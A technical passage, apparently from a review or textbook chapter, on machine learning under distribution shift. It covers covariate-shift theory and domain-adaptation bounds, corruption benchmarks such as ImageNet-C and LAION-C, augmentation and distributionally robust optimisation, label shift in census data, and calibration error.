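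Weighting therefore helps only if the model's misspecification causes more error than the added variance. Ge and colleagues show that the weighted method can find the best fit for the target in misspecified cases where ordinary maximum likelihood does not, however large the sample. Their finite-sample guarantee requires the ratio $w$ to be bounded, and they prove the method minimax optimal only for specially constructed distributions. A very flexible model family can also need weights. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) summarises earlier results for kernel regression, which fits smooth curves of almost any shape. In those results, the unweighted method is minimax optimal if the ratio is bounded, and a version with truncated weights is optimal if only the ratio's second moment is finite.

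The likelihood ratio also has to be estimated from unlabelled inputs, and Lee and Ma note that the weighted fit is highly sensitive to errors in that estimate. They analyse a doubly robust method that also uses a preliminary regression model. The method uses this model to predict labels for the target inputs, and corrects its mistakes using weighted source examples, whose labels are known. The bound on the excess error includes four times the product of the errors in the estimated ratio and the preliminary model. This term vanishes if either is exact, and the remaining terms shrink with more data. The guarantee assumes that the final model family contains the true regression function, so it does not cover the straight line fitted to a parabola.

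### Where source data are thin or absent

A straight line fitted near 0 makes a definite prediction at 3, but a nearly unrestricted family does not link distant inputs in this way. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, assumes only that the true function is bounded and changes gradually, so that nearby inputs $x$ and $x'$ have values within $L\|x-x'\|^\beta$ of each other for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The natural predictor is then an average over the labels of nearby source points. At an input $x$ its squared error behaves like

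$$\big(n\,p_S(x)\big)^{-r},\qquad r=\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. With one input and $\beta=1$, the exponent $r$ is 2/3.

The overall error depends on how often the target visits regions where $p_S$ is small. Zamolodtchikov measures this with a transfer function,

$$\mathcal T(\gamma)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}\big[p_S(x)^{-\gamma}\big],$$

and calls the value of $\gamma$ at which it becomes infinite the transferability index $\gamma^*$. With source data only, the excess error falls essentially as $n^{-\min(\gamma^*,\,r)}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. A low index means that the target has too much of its mass where source data are thin, and the error falls more slowly.

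For exponential distributions, the index is the source mean divided by the target mean. If the means are equal, the index is 1 and the error falls as $n^{-2/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as much data. If the target mean is four times the source mean, the error falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, and the same reduction takes 10,000 times as much data. A broad source avoids this slowdown. For example, if the source follows a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail, and the target follows an exponential one, the index is infinite and the error falls at the full rate. If the source has no data in a region where the target does, the index is 0 and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement with more source data.

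Even a small number of target labels can make up for a low index. In the example with the fourfold mean, suppose there are a million source labels and 10,000 target labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates give an error of 0.032 with the source labels alone, 0.0022 with the target labels alone and 0.0013 with both. The source examples help mostly with common inputs, and the target examples cover inputs that the source rarely contains.

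These rates depend on a regularity condition that exponential and Pareto distributions meet but Gaussian distributions do not, so they cannot be applied to the Gaussian examples. However, they extend the theory to inputs with no upper limit, for which the earlier measures of transfer that Zamolodtchikov discusses become infinite.

### A bound on target error

All of these results assume covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a bound for classification that does not. Let $\mathcal H$ be the family of classifiers under consideration, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target. For every $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

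$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(p_S,p_T)+\lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ can be measured on held-out source data.

The $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence compares the source and target input distributions only on sets of inputs where two classifiers in the family disagree. Each pair of classifiers has a probability of disagreeing on a source input and a probability of disagreeing on a target input. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. If the classifiers are thresholds on a line, the sets of disagreement are intervals.

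The last term is the combined error of the best joint hypothesis,

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

It is small only if some single classifier in the family does well in both environments.

The proof compares $h$ with this best joint hypothesis, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

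The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Estimating it from finite samples adds another term to the bound, which shrinks slowly as the samples grow. For thresholds on a line, this term is still about 0.19 with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each environment and 95% confidence.

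Unlabelled data cannot determine $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ includes the error of $h^*$ on the target, and measuring that error requires true labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists bounds from some thirty papers and marks most of them as also containing a term that cannot be estimated. Among them is the bound in *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009), which replaces the divergence with a distance that works for general losses, such as squared error.

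The earlier classifier with two Gaussian classes shows how loose the bound can be. Its threshold at 0 has an error of 0.16 on clean inputs and 0.31 after noise of variance 3, and it is the best threshold for both. Therefore $\lambda=0.16+0.31=0.47$. The interval on which clean and noisy inputs differ most runs from about $-2$ to $2$, and half the divergence is 0.22. The bound is then

$$0.16+0.22+0.47\approx0.84,$$

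although the true error is 0.31 and guessing would give 0.5. Most of the bound comes from $\lambda$, which is large because the noise destroys information. A large value of the bound is therefore no evidence that adaptation would help.

The bound has also inspired methods that shrink the divergence by training a network to produce features with the same distribution on the source and the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that arguments for these methods treat the representation as fixed and ignore the information it discards. A network that maps every picture to the same vector brings the divergence to zero, but $\lambda$ is then large because no classifier can use that vector to distinguish the classes. The paper proposes bounds that account for the lost information and depend on how far the source inputs cover the target inputs, rather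 than on whether the two have equal densities.

### Assumptions that do not suffice

The bound guarantees success if both the divergence and $\lambda$ are small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether covariate shift could take the place of either condition. They considered methods that receive labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, in any number, and found that it cannot:

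- Covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice.
- Covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ do not suffice.
- A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ do suffice, and covariate shift is then unnecessary.

The proof for the pair of covariate shift and small divergence uses 2,000 equally spaced points on a line. The source consists of every second point, each labeled 0, and the target consists of the 1,000 points in between. The classifiers are thresholds that output 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. In any interval, the numbers of source and target points differ by at most one, so half the divergence is only 0.001.

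Suppose there are two possible targets, one where every label is 0 and one where every label is 1. Covariate shift holds in both, because the source and target share no points, so no point can have different labels in the two. A learner sees the same data in both cases. If its classifier is wrong on a fraction $e$ of one target, it is wrong on $1-e$ of the other, so its error is at least one half on one of them. More source labels or unlabelled target inputs do not lower this bound. The value of $\lambda$ is 0 if all target labels are 0 and 0.999 if all are 1, but the learner would need target labels to tell which value is correct.

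A similar pair of tasks shows that likelihood-ratio weighting can help or harm on the same data. Let the source inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs lie between 0.99 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.97, which is wrong on 1% of source inputs but predicts 0 on the whole target. A weighted fit uses only the source examples above 0.99, which have label 1, so it predicts 1 on the whole target. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are all 1, as covariate shift requires here, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all 0.

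Ben-David and colleagues extend this to a proof for covariate shift and small $\lambda$ by interleaving source and target points between 0.99 and 1, as in the earlier construction. Both versions of the target then satisfy covariate shift. In both, some threshold has a combined error of at most about 2%, because so little of the source lies in that interval. The learner still cannot tell the two versions apart.

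These constructions are arguably artificial. Covariate shift holds in them only because no input occurs in both environments, and in one of the possible targets the labels alternate between neighbouring points. In practice, a barely visible change to one pixel of a photograph rarely changes which animal it shows. If labels change gradually with the input, source points help predict the labels of target points between them, as in Zamolodtchikov's theory. But additional assumptions do not always make the problem easy. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner made strong assumptions about how the source and target relate, and considered a small family of classifiers that includes a perfect one for the target. The total number of examples required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also prove that in some settings most of those examples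 can be unlabelled target inputs, which greatly reduces the need for source labels.

The impossibility theorems do not contradict the optimality of maximum likelihood, because that result assumes a well-specified parametric model with an invertible $\mathcal I_S$ in addition to covariate shift. Under these assumptions, the source determines the parameters, and the parameters fix the label probabilities on the target. The interleaved points have no such link between source and target. Much of the disagreement over whether a fixed predictor can be trusted after a shift is therefore about whether the model family captures the link between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which source data alone cannot confirm.

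### An ambiguity that more unlabelled inputs cannot resolve

Ordinary noise can create a similar ambiguity. In the earlier Gaussian regression, the predictor learned the coefficient 1 from clean inputs of variance 1. In a new environment, the inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The signal may be unchanged while the sensor adds noise of variance 1, in which case the best coefficient is 1/2. Alternatively, the sensor may still be clean and the signal's variance may have risen to 2, in which case covariate shift holds and the best coefficient is still 1.

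For a coefficient $b$, the excess error over the best coefficient $b^*$ is $(b-b^*)^2$ times the variance of the input, or $2(b-b^*)^2$.

| Coefficient | Excess error if the sensor is noisy | Excess error if the signal is wider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The compromise of 3/4 has the smallest worst-case excess, and no curved rule improves on it. For any prediction $g$ at an input $w$,

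$$\left(g-\tfrac w2\right)^2+(g-w)^2=2\left(g-\tfrac{3w}4\right)^2+\tfrac{w^2}8.$$

The last term averages $2/8=0.25$ over the inputs, whatever the prediction rule. The two excess errors therefore add up to at least 0.25, so at least one of them is 0.125 or more. Both explanations fit the unlabelled inputs equally well, as with the earlier sensor whose average reading rose to 2. An adaptive predictor therefore faces the same limit, no matter how many unlabelled inputs it receives.

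A few labels would distinguish the two explanations. If the sensor is noisy, the slope estimated from 20 labelled examples has a standard error of about 0.12, so it will usually fall on the correct side of 3/4. If the signal is wider, the standard error is only 0.05. Repeated readings of the same object would also work, without any labels. If the noise is independent between readings, their covariance equals the variance of the signal, which is 1 if the sensor is noisy and 2 if the signal is wider.

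The ambiguity also depends on the signal and noise both being normal, because their sum is then normal too. If the signal could only be $+1$ or $-1$, widening it would still leave two values, whereas adding noise would spread the readings over the whole line, so we could quickly tell the two apart from unlabelled readings. Photographs are often closer to this case, because grain varies from pixel to pixel in ways that most objects do not.

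## Accuracy on corrupted inputs and remedies that keep the model fixed

For image classifiers, the standard test of accuracy under corruption has long been ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying fifteen corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
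- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the fifteen corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every picture. Some are barely visible, and others nearly destroy the picture. Many corruptions also vary at random within one severity. For example, each picture gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these fifteen corruptions, because the score would then overstate how well a model handles new ones. They supply four others, such as speckle noise, for tuning a model before the test.

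### Mean corruption error

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions hide objects more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average of these ratios over the fifteen corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

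A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on every kind of picture. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before taking the ratio. Suppose AlexNet misclassified 44% of clean pictures and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassified 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error would be 60/80, or 75%, but its relative corruption error would be 36/36, or 100%, because fog adds 36 percentage points to each network's error.

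The first results, from networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, were close to this example:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet but lost slightly more accuracy on corrupted inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two. Larger networks improved on both measures. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington later proved a similar result for random feature regression in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*. In this simpler model, adding parameters beyond the number of training examples never increases the error under covariate shift.

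Scores have risen a great deal since then. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models, many of them trained on images from the web. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed above or close to 60%, and the large web-trained models lost little as severity rose. On an easier version with 16 broad classes, scores levelled off near the maximum, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. Researchers still use it to study confidence and test-time adaptation.

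Classifiers vary widely around these averages. Two that Kim and colleagues tested had almost the same accuracy on clean images but differed by more than 30 percentage points under Gaussian noise. For many other shifts, though, accuracy on the source distribution predicts accuracy on the target distribution almost perfectly.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many kinds of model, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, on one source distribution. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, rescaling both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. On most of the shifts they tried, the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled target accuracy that the line accounts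 for.

| Source | Target | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made in nearly the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures with fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set made in nearly the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
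| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this work as covering more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts. The 2021 paper reports more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations of those models and their training checkpoints. Miller's model count therefore probably includes many checkpoints from the same training runs.

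The line usually differs from the diagonal, where accuracy on the two test sets would be equal. An ordinary ResNet, for example, loses 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10.1, another remake of the CIFAR-10 test set. Training for longer, changing the architecture or using more data from the same source moves a model along the line but rarely off it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not imply this pattern, since it only limits how far the two error rates can differ.

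Miller and colleagues offer a simple Gaussian model in which a line does appear. Let the two classes have means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$, which answers according to the sign of $\theta^\top x$, then has accuracy

$$\mathrm{acc}_S=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

If the shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T)=(\alpha/\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S)$ for every $\theta$, so plotting $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T)$ against $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S)$ gives a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Also moving the means in a random direction adds only a small error when there are many inputs. In the earlier one-feature classifier, the noise doubled the standard deviation without changing the means,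 so the slope would be 1/2. At that slope, a classifier with 84% accuracy on clean inputs falls to 69%, and one with 97.7% falls to 84%.

The derivation assumes that the noise grows in proportion to the spread already in the data. The earlier classifier with two features violates this assumption because only the first feature becomes noisy. Weights of 1 and 2 give 91.0% accuracy on clean inputs, as do weights of 2 and 1. With noise of variance 3 on the first feature, accuracy falls to 85.6% for the first pair of weights and 76.7% for the second. Clean accuracy does not predict this difference because it does not depend on which feature has the larger weight.

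Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. Ordinary Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction, whereas natural images vary far more in some directions than in others. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The line also fails on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours at a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% source accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Many functions fit the source equally well but disagree on the target, which can happen when the source data do not determine the parameters. Strong augmentation reduced the spread in scores but did not remove it.

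Source data may offer few other clues about which of these functions to choose. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, calculated many properties of trained networks, such as how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The measures that best predicted the drop in performance from training images to clean test images did not reliably predict the drop on corrupted ones. Some measures did help, but which ones depended on the architecture and the corruption.

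### Effective robustness

A model with high target accuracy may simply be good at the task. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues formalised in 2020, compares a model's target accuracy with what the line predicts from its source accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_T(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f))+c\big).$$

The slope $a$ and offset $c$ come from models trained in the ordinary way on source data alone. With a slope of 1/2 and no offset, a model with 84% source accuracy should reach 69% on the target. If it reaches 72%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

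Few methods produce such gains on natural shifts. Miller cites earlier studies in which adversarial training, augmentation and distributionally robust optimisation did not beat ordinary training on ImageNet-V2 or the satellite pictures. Pretraining on other data sometimes produces these gains. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on wildlife pictures follow a different line from models trained on wildlife pictures alone, but on the satellite pictures, models with and without pretraining follow the same line.

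Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet models on the CIFAR-10 classes without training them on CIFAR-10. These models lost less accuracy than usual between the original test set and its remake, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the source data too closely. They still lost some accuracy. People score about equally well on both sets, so the new pictures also seem to be harder for current methods.

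A model can have high effective robustness without being useful. The classifier with 97.7% source accuracy and 84% target accuracy lies on the line. If it answers normally 70% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between the two classes, its accuracy falls to 83% on the source and 74% on the target. The line predicts only 69% target accuracy for a model with 83% source accuracy, so effective robustness rises from 0 to about 5 points even though the classifier is worse in both environments. Target accuracy therefore also matters when choosing between models.

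### Training with noise and other augmentations

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures and keeps their labels. The model learns from a wider source distribution but stays fixed after training. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruption robustness, calls augmentation a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness.

For small noise, augmentation is equivalent to a penalty on steep functions, as Christopher Bishop showed in 1995. The earlier regression gives the simplest case. If training adds noise $U$ of variance $t$ to the input, the expected squared error for a coefficient $b$ is

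$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-b(X+U))^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(Y-bX)^2\big]+t\,b^2.$$

The extra term is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method for keeping coefficients small. For a smooth function $f$ and small noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the extra term is approximately

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla f(x)\big],$$

apart from a second term that vanishes when $f$ is already the best prediction. Training with noise therefore flattens the function mainly in the directions in which that noise moves the input. It need not make the function any flatter in the directions of blur or fog.

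In the two-feature example, training with noise on the first feature can even do harm when the noise turns up elsewhere:

| Training inputs | Accuracy on clean inputs | With noise on the first feature | With noise on the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Noise on the first feature | 88.7% | 86.8% | 73.2% |

Augmenting the training data equally with both kinds of noise does not solve the problem for a linear classifier. The two cases are symmetric, so the classifier with the best average accuracy across them weights both features equally, as the clean-trained one does. A linear classifier would need different weights in each case to reach 86.8% in both.

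Image networks can learn far more flexible rules, but they show the same dependence on similarity. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) compared the effects of augmentations and corruptions in a space of image features, and found that an augmentation worked better when its effects were closer to the corruption's. When they tested recent augmentation methods on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, robustness fell considerably. Much of the methods' advantage apparently came from their similarity to the benchmark's corruptions.

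Hendrycks and Dietterich review earlier experiments with similar results, in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it robust to other types. But their own results show wider transfer from training ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures together with copies repainted in other artistic styles, which lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. The repainting discourages the network from relying on texture, which many corruptions disturb. This gain is better evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions than one from training and testing on noise, although repainted pictures may still resemble some corruptions more than others.

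### Web-scale data and LAION-C

Web pictures include grainy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones, so training on them exposes a model to many corruptions without anyone adding them. In terms of the earlier theory, web data include source examples in regions where a clean collection has few or none. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests models on unfamiliar inputs. When they searched LAION, a very large public collection of web pictures, for the names of the corruptions, they easily found pictures that looked like the benchmark's.

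They built LAION-C to be less familiar. It has six distortions, again with five severities:

- a mosaic that replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour
- shifted strips and colours, like a digital glitch
- short vertical lines in place of the original detail
- overlapping geometric shapes
- small "stickers" cut from other pictures
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares

A standard measure of distance between image features put LAION about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C's distortions are rarer on the web than ImageNet-C's, but it doesn't show that they are absent. Li and colleagues also treat low accuracy as a sign that a distortion is novel, which is weaker evidence because models can find familiar distortions hard too.

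The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, so guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

| Model or observer | Clean accuracy, 1,000 ImageNet classes | Accuracy on LAION-C, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% |
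| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2% |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between the two ViT models is still informative. Both were trained on LAION pictures, but the larger one scored 21 points higher, so exposure to web pictures alone does not explain its accuracy. The larger model also divides each picture into finer patches, and the test does not separate the effect of patch size from that of model size.

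Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the larger ViT on ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. At the strongest severity, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitch | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Checkerboard | 56.6% | 92.5% |
| Mosaic | 14.7% | 47.7% |

Before fine-tuning, most of the errors on the first three distortions were avoidable, because the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the class. For the mosaic, the remaining errors could come from lost information or from incomplete training. Accuracy on clean pictures in the same 16 classes fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

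A single fixed network could therefore handle both clean pictures and all six distortions. It had failed mainly because its training data did not include them. A picture made of vertical lines shows how it was distorted, unlike a single reading in the noisy regression.

Fine-tuning on the test distortions is meant to help a model handle them, so the resulting gain is not evidence of robustness to other distortions. The 57.3% accuracy before fine-tuning is better evidence of such robustness. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, rankings on the two benchmarks also agreed fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.66. If there are no ties, the benchmarks order about 83% of model pairs the same way. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar distortions, although both rankings may partly reflect general accuracy.

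Some of the accuracy on LAION-C may also depend on cues that other shifts would remove. The best models clearly outperform the best human observer on the sticker distortion, even though stickers cover about 92% of the object at the strongest severity. Li and colleagues suggest that the models use what remains of the background. This works when boats appear on water and birds in the sky, but it would fail if the usual backgrounds changed.

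### Distributionally robust optimisation

Augmentation and web data both change the training examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss on the source, it minimises the worst average loss over a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal Q$, called the ambiguity set, often contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the source. It can instead contain every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source. With $\alpha=0.1$, training minimises the average loss over the 10% of examples with the largest losses.

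Protecting against the worst case usually increases error in other cases. In the earlier regression, let $\mathcal Q$ contain a clean environment and one with noise of variance 1. The error with coefficient $b$ is $0.1+(1-b)^2$ in the first and $b^2$ higher in the second. The noisy environment is therefore always the worse one, so DRO fits $b$ to it alone.

| Training method | Coefficient | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs | Average |
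|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix of clean and noisy data | 2/3 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| DRO over both environments | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Separate coefficient for each environment | 1 and 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Compared with training on the mix, DRO lowers the error on noisy inputs from 0.66 to 0.60 but raises the error on clean inputs from 0.21 to 0.35. This may be worthwhile if failure in the noisy environment is especially harmful. The method in the last row requires information about which environment it is in, and the fixed coefficients do not use that information.

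DRO also cannot prepare a model for inputs that $\mathcal Q$ leaves out. The set is often defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source, which is infinite for any distribution that places probability where the source has none. The set then contains only reweighted versions of the source, so it has no foggy pictures if the source has none. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, allows new inputs, but a set large enough to include heavy fog will also include many changes that never occur.

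In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models on tabular US census data. The choice of model family, such as decision trees or neural networks, mattered much more than the ambiguity set, whose effect varied from task to task. DRO's worst-case distributions also did not match the real target states. When the researchers trained tree models on one such distribution, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but overall accuracy dropped a lot. Namkoong concludes that researchers should base ambiguity sets on observed shifts rather than on mathematical convenience. He considers DRO useful when a few known groups describe the shift well, as in work on fairness between demographic groups.

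### When the labels change: WhyShift

The remedies above can only partly help when $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so that the same input calls for a different prediction in the target environment. Namkoong reports that WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues built largely from US census data, contains 169 pairs of training and target data with a significant loss of performance. In 80% of them, the loss came mainly from such a change.

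A decomposition that Namkoong presents shows how to separate the causes. Let $L_S(x)$ be a model's average loss at input $x$ when labels follow the source, and $L_T(x)$ its average loss when they follow the target. Let $q$ be a distribution over inputs that occur in both environments. The increase in loss is then

$$\mathbb E_T[L_T]-\mathbb E_S[L_S]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[L_S]-\mathbb E_S[L_S]}_{\text{more hard inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[L_T]-\mathbb E_q[L_S]}_{\text{changed label probabilities}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_T[L_T]-\mathbb E_q[L_T]}_{\text{new inputs}}.$$

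Likelihood-ratio weighting addresses the first term. This term was substantial when developers trained an employment model mostly on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population, so weighting might have helped. When the training data contained only people in that age group, the loss came mainly from the third term, and the remedy is to label examples of older people. The second term is zero under covariate shift, so methods that assume covariate shift don't reduce it.

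Methods that assume covariate shift miss the main cause of the performance loss in 80% of the WhyShift pairs. Unlabelled target inputs could help only if they indicate how the label probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ have changed, but these methods assume that those probabilities stay the same. In this benchmark, source accuracy also no longer tends to predict target accuracy when $p(y\mid x)$ changes strongly.

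The 80% figure does not apply to distribution shifts in general. All 169 pairs involve a significant loss, and census tables omit many things that affect a person's income or employment. A clear photograph usually shows most of what determines its label, so changes in $p(y\mid x)$ are probably less common in image data.

Omitted information can often explain why $p(y\mid x)$ changes. If $z$ is a feature that the model does not receive, then

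$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

The left side can differ between environments even if $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the same in both. Suppose that in some occupation, 60% of people who speak English well earn above a threshold, and 20% of the others do. If 90% of workers in one place speak English well and 20% do in another, then 56% of workers in the first place earn above the threshold and 28% in the second. A model without the language feature gives the same prediction in both places, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, however much data it has from the first.

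Namkoong describes a similar case with a model trained in California and used in Puerto Rico. Adding language features to the training data improved its performance in Puerto Rico, and the model could remain fixed. Noise changes label probabilities in the same way, but here the missing $z$ is the clean picture. That is much harder to obtain than an answer to a census question, unless the camera can take another exposure.

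## Confidence of image classifiers on corrupted inputs

If noise has erased whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog, no change to the model can restore the lost accuracy. Its confidence could still match its lower accuracy, however. If a classifier gives 55% instead of 98% for a ruined picture, the user has a reason to take another one.

Image classifiers compute a score $g_i$ for each of $k$ classes and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

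$$p_i=\frac{\exp(g_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^k\exp(g_j)}.$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction $\hat Y$, and its probability is the confidence $\hat P$. By the definition in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb P(\hat Y=Y\mid\hat P=p)=p\qquad\text{for every }p\in[0,1].$$

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is defined for one joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a classifier can be calibrated on the source distribution but not on the target.

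### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap times share of predictions |
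|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

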